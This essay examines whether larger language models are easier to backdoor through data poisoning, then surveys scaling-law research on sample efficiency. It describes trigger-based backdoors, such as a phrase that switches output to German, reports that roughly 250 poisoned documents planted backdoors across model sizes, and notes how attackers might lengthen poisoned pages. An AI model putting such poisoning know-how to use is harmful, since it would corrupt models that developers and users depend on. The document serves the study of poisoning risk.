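# Sample Efficiency in Larger Neural Networks and the Risk of Data Poisoning

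## How sample efficiency and data poisoning meet

Data poisoning means adding examples to a machine-learning model's training data to change what it learns. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable because their developers gather training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, and larger models usually need fewer. If a larger model learns more from each example, it may also learn more from each malicious one. But developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed amount of malicious text makes up a smaller share of the training data. Whether planting a behaviour gets easier or harder as models grow depends on which effect is stronger, which general reasoning can't determine.

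### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Both N and D have become very large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Only 49 billion of those parameters are active for any one token, so "size" can mean either the total or the active parameter count.

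Training works by prediction. For each token in a passage, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token: about 0.7 for a probability of one in two, about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty is the loss, and lower is better. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss and grows as the text becomes harder to predict. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. These directions together form the gradient, and one adjustment of all the parameters is a gradient step:

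new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The batch is the set of passages that share one step, and the learning rate, η, controls the size of that step. Practical training methods also rescale the step in other ways. The averaging matters for poisoning because a poisoned passage normally shares its step with many clean ones. An epoch is a full pass through the training data.

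*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a real training run. In pretraining, the long first phase on a vast general corpus, the 7-billion-parameter model processed 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or about 1.4 million gradient steps. The team then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as code and mathematics, and on 50 billion more to extend the length of text it could handle. Finally, post-training turned this base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on sample answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. An attacker might target any of these phases, through web pages that end up in the pretraining corpus or through people who supply fine-tuning examples.

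### Backdoors and how researchers test for them

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, broadly defines poisoning attacks as attacks during the training stage. It traces the first known one to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice. A backdoor, by contrast, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. According to NIST, the first backdoor attack was made in 2017, against image classifiers. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the trained classifier then gave any image with the patch the label they had chosen.

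A harmless backdoor in a text model could switch the language of its output. Suppose a model normally continues English text in English, and someone adds documents to its training data in which English turns into German after a certain phrase. If the backdoor works, the model switches to German when a prompt contains the phrase and otherwise continues in English as before. To test for it, a researcher adds the phrase to 100 prompts that were not in the training data and counts the German continuations. If there are 90, the attack success rate is 90%.

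That number alone would not show a working backdoor, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a language switch of this kind and also checked whether the model kept to its language without the trigger and when the prompt held a similar but different phrase. They also studied a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which they measured by the rise in the output's perplexity instead of a success rate. Testing for either backdoor requires knowing the trigger, and a developer who does not know it can run many ordinary evaluations without seeing anything odd.

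### Two effects that pull against each other

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger models reach the same performance with fewer gradient steps and fewer data points. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a larger model also reaches a lower loss when trained on the same number of tokens. Applied to poisoning, this suggests that each malicious document might push a larger model further towards the planted behaviour.

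Dilution works the other way. Write k for the poison count, the number of poisoned documents in training, and ℓ for their average length in tokens. The poison share is then

ε = kℓ / D

so for a fixed k it falls in proportion as D rises. A common rule of thumb, from the 2022 Chinchilla study, is that a fixed computing budget yields the lowest loss at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule a model twenty times larger gets twenty times more text. The table works this through with invented round numbers, for 200 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each, scattered at random, and batches of 2 million tokens.

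| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 1 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 20 billion | 400 billion |
| Poison count (k) | 200 | 200 |
| Poison share (ε) | 1 token in 100,000 | 1 token in 2 million |
| Gradient steps in total | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Steps that contain poison | about 200 | about 200 |
| Average spacing of poisoned documents | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |

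Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of quite different sizes. They had set out to challenge the assumption that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. Under that assumption, scale is a natural defence, because the attacker on the larger model would need 4,000 documents to keep the share at one token in 100,000.

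Let k* be the smallest number of poisoned examples that produces a chosen attack success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that k* grows in proportion to Dᵃ and shrinks in proportion to Nᵇ, where D is the amount of training data and N is the model size. Then a measures the strength of dilution, and b measures how much a larger model helps the attacker. The old assumption that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. When N and D grow by the same factor, k* changes by that factor raised to the power a − b. If both exponents are one half, twentyfold growth in data multiplies k* by about 4.5 and twentyfold growth in model size divides it by about 4.5, so k* stays the same. It would also stay the same if both exponents were zero. An experiment that scales model size and data together can therefore measure only the difference between the two effects,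 and separating them requires experiments that hold either N or D fixed.

The distinction matters in practice because developers do not keep to 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on roughly 850 tokens per parameter. Training a small model on that much text dilutes any poison in the data but does not give the model the sample efficiency of a larger network.

### Poison count, poison share and poisoned steps

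Discussions of poisoning often fail to distinguish the poison count, the poison share and the number of gradient steps that contain poison. In the table, the share falls twentyfold while the count and the number of poisoned steps stay constant, so an experiment with that design could not separate the effect of the count from the effect of the number of poisoned steps.

A different design can separate the number of poisoned samples from the number of training steps that contain them. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied both the fraction of poisoned samples within a poisoned batch and how often such a batch appeared. For example, one setting had 10% poison in every batch, and another had 50% poison in every fifth batch. Over 100 steps, both settings give the same number of poisoned samples and the same overall share, but the poison appears in 100 steps in the first and 20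 in the second.

Batch size also matters. At a fixed batch size, as in the table, poison makes up one part in 2,000 of a poisoned batch for both models, but the larger model takes more clean steps between poisoned documents. Those clean updates may overwrite some of what the model learned from the poison, an effect researchers call interference. If the larger model's batches were twenty times larger instead, a poisoned document would still appear every 50 steps, but it would make up only one part in 40,000 of its batch. The poison's share of the training data is the same in both cases, but the sequence of updates differs, which probably matters at least sometimes. Real runs tend to combine the two approaches. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, doubled the batch size when they moved from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

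The count of poisoned documents should include only those that training reaches, which may be far fewer than an attacker has published. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a pretraining run used 210 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.28 trillion, about 9% of one pass. If 200 poisoned documents were spread evenly through such a corpus, training would reach about 18 of them. Training for several epochs has the opposite effect, because it repeats each poisoned example. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples for ten epochs, so the model was trained on a poisoned example 5,000 times. The study also varied the batch size, which changes the average number of poisoned examples per batch but not their count or share in the dataset. With that mixture, a batch of 128 holds 0.64 poisoned examples on average and a batch of 32 holds 0.16.

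Documents also differ in length. Anthropic, which develops Claude and was a partner in the work of Souly and colleagues, points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer. This would increase the share of poisoned tokens without increasing the number of poisoned documents. Theorists may prefer to work with tokens instead of documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) defines ε as the probability that any given token is poisoned. This definition is mathematically convenient, but it does not distinguish between a few long poisoned documents and many short ones.

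### Average loss, memorised text and planted rules

Different things a model might learn are also easy to confuse. Research on scaling mostly measures average loss, whereas a backdoor attack requires the model to learn a specific rule, such as "after this phrase, write German", and apply it to prompts that were not in the training data.

Learning such a rule barely changes the average loss. For the larger model in the table, suppose that learning the backdoor cuts the loss on poisoned tokens by 5, an enormous improvement. Since those tokens are one in 2 million, the average loss falls by only 0.0000025, too little to see on a training curve. Measuring on clean text does not help either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* compares the perplexity of poisoned and unpoisoned models on clean data, which is a sensible gauge of general damage, but a backdoor that had no effect without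 its trigger could leave the two perplexities almost equal.

Even for ordinary abilities, loss is an imperfect predictor of behaviour. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss on held-out text can perform differently on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which models with equal loss had equal capabilities, even across different sizes and architectures, provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. Poisoning changes that data, if only by a token in a million, and the planted behaviour depends on the change. Models with equal loss might therefore have the same general ability but differ in whether they learned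 a backdoor.

Verbatim memorisation is a different outcome. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a typical definition: a sequence counts as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly when it always picks the most probable token. The paper questions how robust this strict test is, partly because boilerplate code can pass it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) contrasts exact reproduction with generalisation, the use of learned patterns to produce new output. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) places the recall of facts and arithmetic between the two. A backdoor probably falls between them as well. The link between phrase and behaviour is arbitrary, so the model has to learn it from particular documents, but the behaviour must then work on new prompts.

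*FictionalQA* (2025) illustrates how memorizing documents can differ from learning something that carries over to new text. The study fine-tuned models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models learned to recite the documents they had trained on, but recited almost nothing from similar documents held back for testing. Yet the loss on the held-back documents fell before rising again, a sign that the models had for a time picked up facts or style that applied to unseen text. Measuring only recitation would have missed this. Likewise, a model might recite a poisoned document but still use English when continuing a new prompt that contains the trigger, or it might follow the trigger reliably without being able to reproduce any poisoned document.

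The argument that larger models must be easier to poison therefore has a gap. Kaplan and colleagues described sample efficiency in terms of average loss on ordinary text, where most patterns recur many times. Extending this to backdoors requires two assumptions: that the larger model keeps its advantage on a few hundred rare documents among billions of tokens, and that it learns the rule from them and not just their wording. Both are plausible, but evidence about average loss cannot establish either.

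## What scaling laws say about learning from fewer examples

The claim that larger models are more sample-efficient comes from research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers can use such a formula to calculate how many training tokens a model of a given size needs to reach a chosen loss. By this calculation, larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. The saving has a limit, which depends on the chosen loss and on constants that researchers are still revising.

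### The first joint formula

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from about a thousand to a billion parameters. They used WebText2, a dataset of about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in model size: multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. The exponent was about 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. For large models trained on limited text, the exponent for data was about 0.095, and doubling the text lowered the loss by about 6%. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two relationships in one formula:

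L(N, D) = [(N₀ / N)^(α/β) + D₀ / D]^β

Here α is the exponent for size and β is the exponent for data. N₀ and D₀ are constants that depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens. A joint fit gave α = 0.076 and β = 0.103, close to the separate estimates. As N grows without limit, the first term disappears and only the power law in data remains, so even an infinitely large model would need a certain amount of text to reach a given loss.

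D in this formula means distinct text, which a model could reread until its loss on held-out text stopped falling. For the number of gradient steps, S, the team fitted a separate formula:

L(N, S) = (N₀ / N)^0.077 + (S₀ / S)^0.76

The two formulas imply different savings. For a loss of 3.0, the fitted constants give about 17,800 steps for a model with 100 million parameters and 3,700 for one with a billion, nearly a fivefold reduction. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the most efficient batch size depended on the loss and not directly on the model's size, so the amount of text processed falls in about the same proportion. But the distinct text required falls only from about 760 million tokens to 460 million, presumably because a smaller model can make up some of the difference by training on the same text more than once. The later scaling laws discussed here mostly concern models that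 pass through their data once, so that every token processed is a distinct one.

### Why the advice changed in 2022

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade size against data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended about five times as many parameters and twice as much data. Over the following two years, developers built very large models without adding much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

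Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that, as compute increases, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between size and data in three ways. They looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget along many training curves, varied model size while holding the budget fixed, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. In the three estimates, the best model size grew as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 work. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and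 Gopher scored 60.0%.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which developers normally lower during a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point, so the earlier method underestimated how well short runs perform. They also noted that most of the earlier models were much smaller than theirs, and that the trend bends slightly as models grow. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) instead closed the gap between the two results by shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, and by adjusting the learning rate and batch size to suit each model's size. These changes lowered the loss considerably at small compute budgets and only marginally at large ones. Some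 of the advantage that the 2020 experiments found for large models may therefore have come from poor settings for small ones.

The third of the Chinchilla methods, the formula, is the most useful for studying sample efficiency:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

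### Tokens needed for a target loss

To find the tokens that a model of size N needs to reach a target loss L*, set L equal to L* and move everything except the data term to the other side:

B / D^β = L* − E − A / N^α

The right-hand side is the room left for the data penalty once the text's own unpredictability and the model's limited size have taken their shares. Solving for D gives

D = (B / (L* − E − A / N^α))^(1/β)

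For a target loss of 2.3, subtracting E leaves 0.61 for the size penalty and the data term. A model with a billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.354, which leaves 0.256 for the data term. Dividing 410.7 by 0.256 gives about 1,604, and raising that to the power 1/0.28 gives about 280 billion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters has a size penalty of 0.162, which leaves 0.448, so it needs about 38 billion tokens. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so the data term can use the whole 0.61 and the model needs about 13 billion tokens.

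So the first tenfold increase in size cuts the data requirement by a factor of about seven, and all further increases combined cut it by at most another factor of three. Most of that remaining saving comes early, since a 100-billion-parameter model would need only about 20 billion tokens.

The formula has no solution when the size penalty alone keeps the loss above the target. With these constants, a model below about 200 million parameters could never reach a loss of 2.3, however much text it processed. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to separate two advantages of size. A smaller model can match some of a larger model's advantage in loss by training on more data, and only that part is a matter of sample efficiency. It cannot match the rest with any amount of data.

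### How far the answer depends on the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. They found two problems with the published constants. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% larger at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software had also stopped before it found the best constants, which the original team confirmed. The re-fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

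The table repeats the calculation for a target loss of 2.3 with all three sets of constants. The entries are billions of tokens.

| Constants | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 280 | 38 | 20 | 13 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 203 | 26 | 14 | 8.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 344 | 26 | 13 | 8.7 |

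Undoing the rounding reduces every figure by more than a quarter. The re-fit then barely changes the figures for the larger models but raises the number of tokens the billion-parameter model needs by about 70%. Under the re-fit, that model's loss can never fall below about 2.17, which is close to the target of 2.3, so a small change in the constants greatly changes the number of tokens required.

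For the same reason, no single number describes how much more sample-efficient a larger model is. Under the re-fit, a model with one billion parameters needs about 2.8 times as many tokens as one with 10 billion to reach a loss of 2.6. The ratio rises to 13 at a loss of 2.3 and to roughly 370 at 2.2, where the smaller model would need some 26 trillion tokens. The smaller model cannot reach a loss below 2.17 with any number of tokens.

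The right-hand columns of the table are less reliable than the left-hand ones. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on 13 billion tokens would have only about 0.13 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute budgets. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. The cause of the high losses is unclear, but they suggest that very large models trained on very little text may do worse than the formula implies, which would lower the ceiling on sample efficiency in practice.

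The practical advice has held up better than the individual constants. The original parametric fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although the team had used 20, and the re-fit gives about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again with a more precise method and also found that the best model size grows as roughly the square root of compute. Its confidence interval was more than forty times wider than the one first reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from counts based on a standard formula, but switching between the counts made no meaningful difference to the fitted constants or to the ratio of about 20.

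That robustness has limits. When Schaeffer and colleagues shifted every model's parameter count up or down by a constant, as including or excluding the vocabulary table would, the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. All their tests used the same data and the same formula, so they could not show whether the formula is right.

### Whether each token teaches a larger model more

The Chinchilla formula adds a size term to a data term, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. The rate at which loss falls with additional data is

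−∂L/∂D = βB / D^(β+1)

In this scaling law, models of any size that have processed the same number of tokens (D) gain the same reduction in loss from the next one. A larger model reaches a target loss sooner because its size penalty is smaller throughout, not because it learns more per token. Under the re-fit, the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model is about 0.197 lower than that of a 1-billion-parameter model at every value of D.

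The best-known scaling law therefore doesn't show that larger models learn more from each document, even for ordinary text, so it doesn't support the idea that each malicious document affects them more. But the formula may be too simple, because its additive form assumes that the effect of more data doesn't depend on model size.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the assumption directly. They used two grids of training runs, one with 404 combinations of size and data and another with 134, and estimated how the benefit of additional data changes with model size. An additive law requires that change to be zero. They found a nonzero interaction across the whole grid, mostly in the direction that favours larger models: increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their alternative formula adds a single exponent,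 k:

L(N, D) = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. With any other value, the benefit of data depends on model size, as it did in Kaplan's formula. On held-out runs, the average error fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests, and it improved most where model size and data were badly out of proportion. For the largest runs in the smaller grid, which were well beyond the range used for fitting, the error fell from 5.17% to 0.70%.

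Other recent work also supports an interaction. *Predictable Scale* (2025), the source of the 404 runs, fitted a data term whose coefficient and exponent both vary with model size. However, Videau and colleagues found that its formula predicted held-out losses less accurately than theirs in nearly every test. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and found that formulas with an explicit interaction worked particularly well for models that had processed an unusually small or large amount of text for their size.

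A larger model probably does learn more from each additional token, but the effect looks small. Videau and colleagues summarised the slope of loss against data as a power law in model size and data, with an exponent of about 0.07 on model size. After the same amount of training data, a model ten times larger therefore gains about 17% more from the next token. They treat the summary as a diagnostic and not a law, so the figure is rough. If the effect of a poisoned document grew at the same rate, which is a large assumption, a model twenty times larger would need about a fifth fewer poisoned documents for the same effect. That reduction is far smaller than the twentyfold dilution that comes from scaling data in proportion to model size.

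Extrapolating these results to the largest models is risky. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard Chinchilla fitting procedure on four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, equally good fits gave predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation, but in a synthetic example near-optimal fits still diverged widely. Predictions also depend on the choice of formula. According to Videau and colleagues, the best ratio of tokens to parameters at the scale of the largest current runs differs a hundredfold between their law and the additive one.

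### Equal loss and equal data

Calling larger models "more sample-efficient" compares models at equal loss. Models can also be compared at equal data, or with each trained on the amount of data recommended for its size. If an attacker contributes a fixed number of documents, the poisoned share of the training data is higher for the larger model in the first comparison, the same for both models in the second, and lower for the larger model in the third. The table uses the re-fitted constants for models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters.

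| What the experimenter holds fixed | Tokens, 1 billion parameters | Tokens, 10 billion parameters | Loss, smaller and larger | Poison share in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 billion | 200 billion | 2.33 and 2.13 | The same |
| Loss | 344 billion | 26 billion | 2.30 and 2.30 | 13 times higher |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 20 billion | 200 billion | 2.53 and 2.13 | 10 times lower |

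If the larger model were easier to poison at equal loss, the cause might be its size, or it might just be that the poisoned share of its training data was 13 times higher. Comparing the models at equal data avoids this problem, but then the larger model is also more capable. It is hard to avoid both problems at once, because any two of size, data and loss determine the third.

How quickly the models seem to learn also depends on whether they are compared at equal data or equal loss. In the additive law, their loss falls at the same rate at equal data. At an equal loss of 2.3, the larger model's loss falls about 34 times faster per token because it is much earlier in its training, when each token still makes a big difference. The formula does not include any effect of size on how much a model extracts from each document, though someone who saw only the second figure could easily conclude that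 the larger network extracts far more.

### What an average leaves out

All of these laws describe average loss, and they are far too imprecise to detect a backdoor. Even on interpolation, where fits do best, the formula from Videau and colleagues had an average error of about 0.33% on their own grid, or roughly 0.008 at a loss of 2.3. That error is about 3,000 times the 0.0000025 change in loss from learning the backdoor in the earlier example, so a scaling law could fit every run almost perfectly whether or not the models had learned the backdoor.

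Models can learn individual things abruptly even when their average loss falls smoothly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in context across more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Much of the improvement on a given token came in a fairly short stretch of training. These stretches came at different times for different tokens, and adding them up reproduced the smooth slope of the overall curve. A model might learn a planted rule in the same way, with little visible effect up to some number of examples and a rapid change after it. The exponent of the average curve would not show where that change occurs.

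Models with the same average loss can also differ greatly in one area. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with documents about the programming language Rust cut to 3% of their usual share. When its loss on other material matched that of a model trained on unfiltered data, it predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for the other model. The two models were the same size, so the difference came from the data. Models of different sizes can show a similar gap. Huang and colleagues report that only their larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

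Yet general ability does help a model learn a specific subject. When the same researchers resumed training the filtered model on the complete corpus, it closed half the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed from scratch to reach the same accuracy. Twelve smaller models, with 20 million to 300 million parameters, had trained without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half the gap with between 1.9% and 7.5% of the domain tokens needed from scratch. That percentage showed no trend with model size, so prior training did not save the larger models in this range a greater proportion of tokens, though a larger model might still need fewer tokens in absolute terms.

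A further experiment in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* withheld the names of capital cities from the training of 7-billion-parameter models and later restored them. From the final checkpoint, two models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens it had taken to learn the capitals from scratch. The experiment also tested a scrambled list that assigned capitals to the wrong countries. Learning the scrambled list took 1.3 times as many tokens as the true one from scratch, but 12 times as many from the final checkpoint. Together these figures suggest that earlier training reduced the tokens needed to between 1% and 2% of the from-scratch amount for the true list, and to between 10% and 17% for the scrambled list. The link between a trigger and a planted behaviour is arbitrary in much the same way as a wrong capital. A model's general progress, which is what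 average loss mostly measures, may therefore help an attacker much less than it helps someone teaching the model a fact that fits the rest of its training data.

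## Larger models when the data cannot grow

A developer who runs out of fresh text can still train a larger model by passing over the same text several times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. On a fixed corpus, a larger model may reach a lower or higher loss than a smaller one, depending largely on how the developer trains it.

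### Overfitting on repeated text

A model overfits when it learns details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling, but its loss on held-out text, the validation loss, levels off and then rises. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), models of one size reached their lowest validation loss after about 9 to 14 passes over the training text, and larger models reached theirs in fewer passes.

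In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla formula to repeated text by replacing the token count with a smaller, effective one. For U distinct tokens and R further passes after the first,

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Repeated text is worth almost as much as fresh text for up to about four passes, but later repeats add almost nothing. The formula cannot describe a loss that rises with more repetition, because the number of effective tokens never falls as passes increase.

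Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest form is

P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model's size doubles the cost of each extra pass.

Larger models can still be the better choice. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best choice under the Chinchilla formula was 700 million parameters and ten passes, while under a more flexible version of the penalty formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model reached a lower perplexity (17.7 compared with 20.4). Muennighoff's team had advised smaller models and more passes, but they had borrowed their Chinchilla constants from another team's runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the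 constants to the 2023 runs, the recommendation became larger models and fewer passes.

Repeating only part of a corpus can also harm a model, as Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) updated that work in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, using models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. They drew 10% of the training tokens from a pool of repeated documents and varied the pool's size. The loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At those numbers, the smallest model did no better than a run without repeats on 81% of the compute, and the largest no better than one on 67%. Within this range of sizes, larger models were harmed more, and their loss peaked at fewer repeats.

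### Weight decay and the advantage of size

Kim and colleagues studied how much larger models could help if text were scarce and compute unlimited. They fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate and the number of passes for each. With this standard method, a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss was about 0.02 higher than the 600-million one's. The larger model had 16 layers and the smaller one 24, which may explain some of the difference. Overfitting probably contributed too, because when every model made four passes over the corpus, larger models had lower training loss but higher validation loss.

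The remedy was stronger regularisation, a general name for changes to training that discourage a model from fitting the peculiarities of its data. Weight decay, the form they used, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each gradient step:

new parameters = (1 − ηλ) × old parameters − η × update

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, which developers usually set to 0.1. Training constantly reinforces a pattern that recurs throughout the corpus, so the pattern survives the shrinking, but it reinforces a detail found in one passage only once per pass through the data.

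For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best λ was 3.2 and the peak learning rate was 0.001, so each step at that rate removed 0.32% of every parameter. One pass through the data took about 760 steps. By a rough calculation, the change to the parameters from training on a single passage would shrink to less than a tenth of its size before the passage appeared again, if nothing else reinforced it. With the usual λ of 0.1, more than nine-tenths of the change would remain.

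The best λ was 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell at every increase in size and closely followed

L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions. The part of the loss above 3.43 roughly halves each time the model doubles in size. The formula gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion, so the largest model is already close to the limit for this corpus. Four model sizes are few for fitting three constants, although the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

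Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay (λ = 1.0) cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%, but it raised the loss at every compute budget when models trained on their data only once.

### Why several models can beat one larger model

According to the fitted formula, even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues got below it with ensembles, training several models of the same size with different random starting values and data orders and then averaging their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models were enough. The estimated limit for an unlimited number of such models was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model made twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay. Those settings are worse for a single model because it overfits more, but the models in an ensemble overfit in different ways, so averaging cancels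 some of their errors.

Kim and colleagues base their explanation on a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which data may contain several clues, any one of which is often enough for a good prediction. A single training run, even of a larger model, tends to pick up one of them, while separate runs pick up different ones, so averaging their predictions uses more of the information in the corpus. In an early experiment, an ensemble of ten jointly trained models beat a single model by only 0.02, whereas an ensemble of eight independently trained 300-million-parameter models beat the best single model of that size by about 0.25.

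According to the fits, making the models in an ensemble larger still lowers the loss that the ensemble can reach. Even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would not reach 3.43, while letting both the number of models and their size grow without bound gives an estimated loss of 3.17. To match that, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much distinct text, about a billion tokens instead of 200 million. This figure is extrapolated from several fitted curves. The best ensemble that the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and the best single model reduced it by a factor of 2.09.

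A small model can also achieve much of the gain. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of that text and the original corpus. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, lower than the 3.43 limit for an infinitely large model trained on the original text alone.

### How training choices change the value of size

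Batch size also affects how much a larger model helps. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained three models on a billion distinct tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The table gives the lowest validation loss for batches of 512 and 64 passages, with 4,096 tokens per passage.

| Parameters | 512 passages per batch | 64 passages per batch |
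|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

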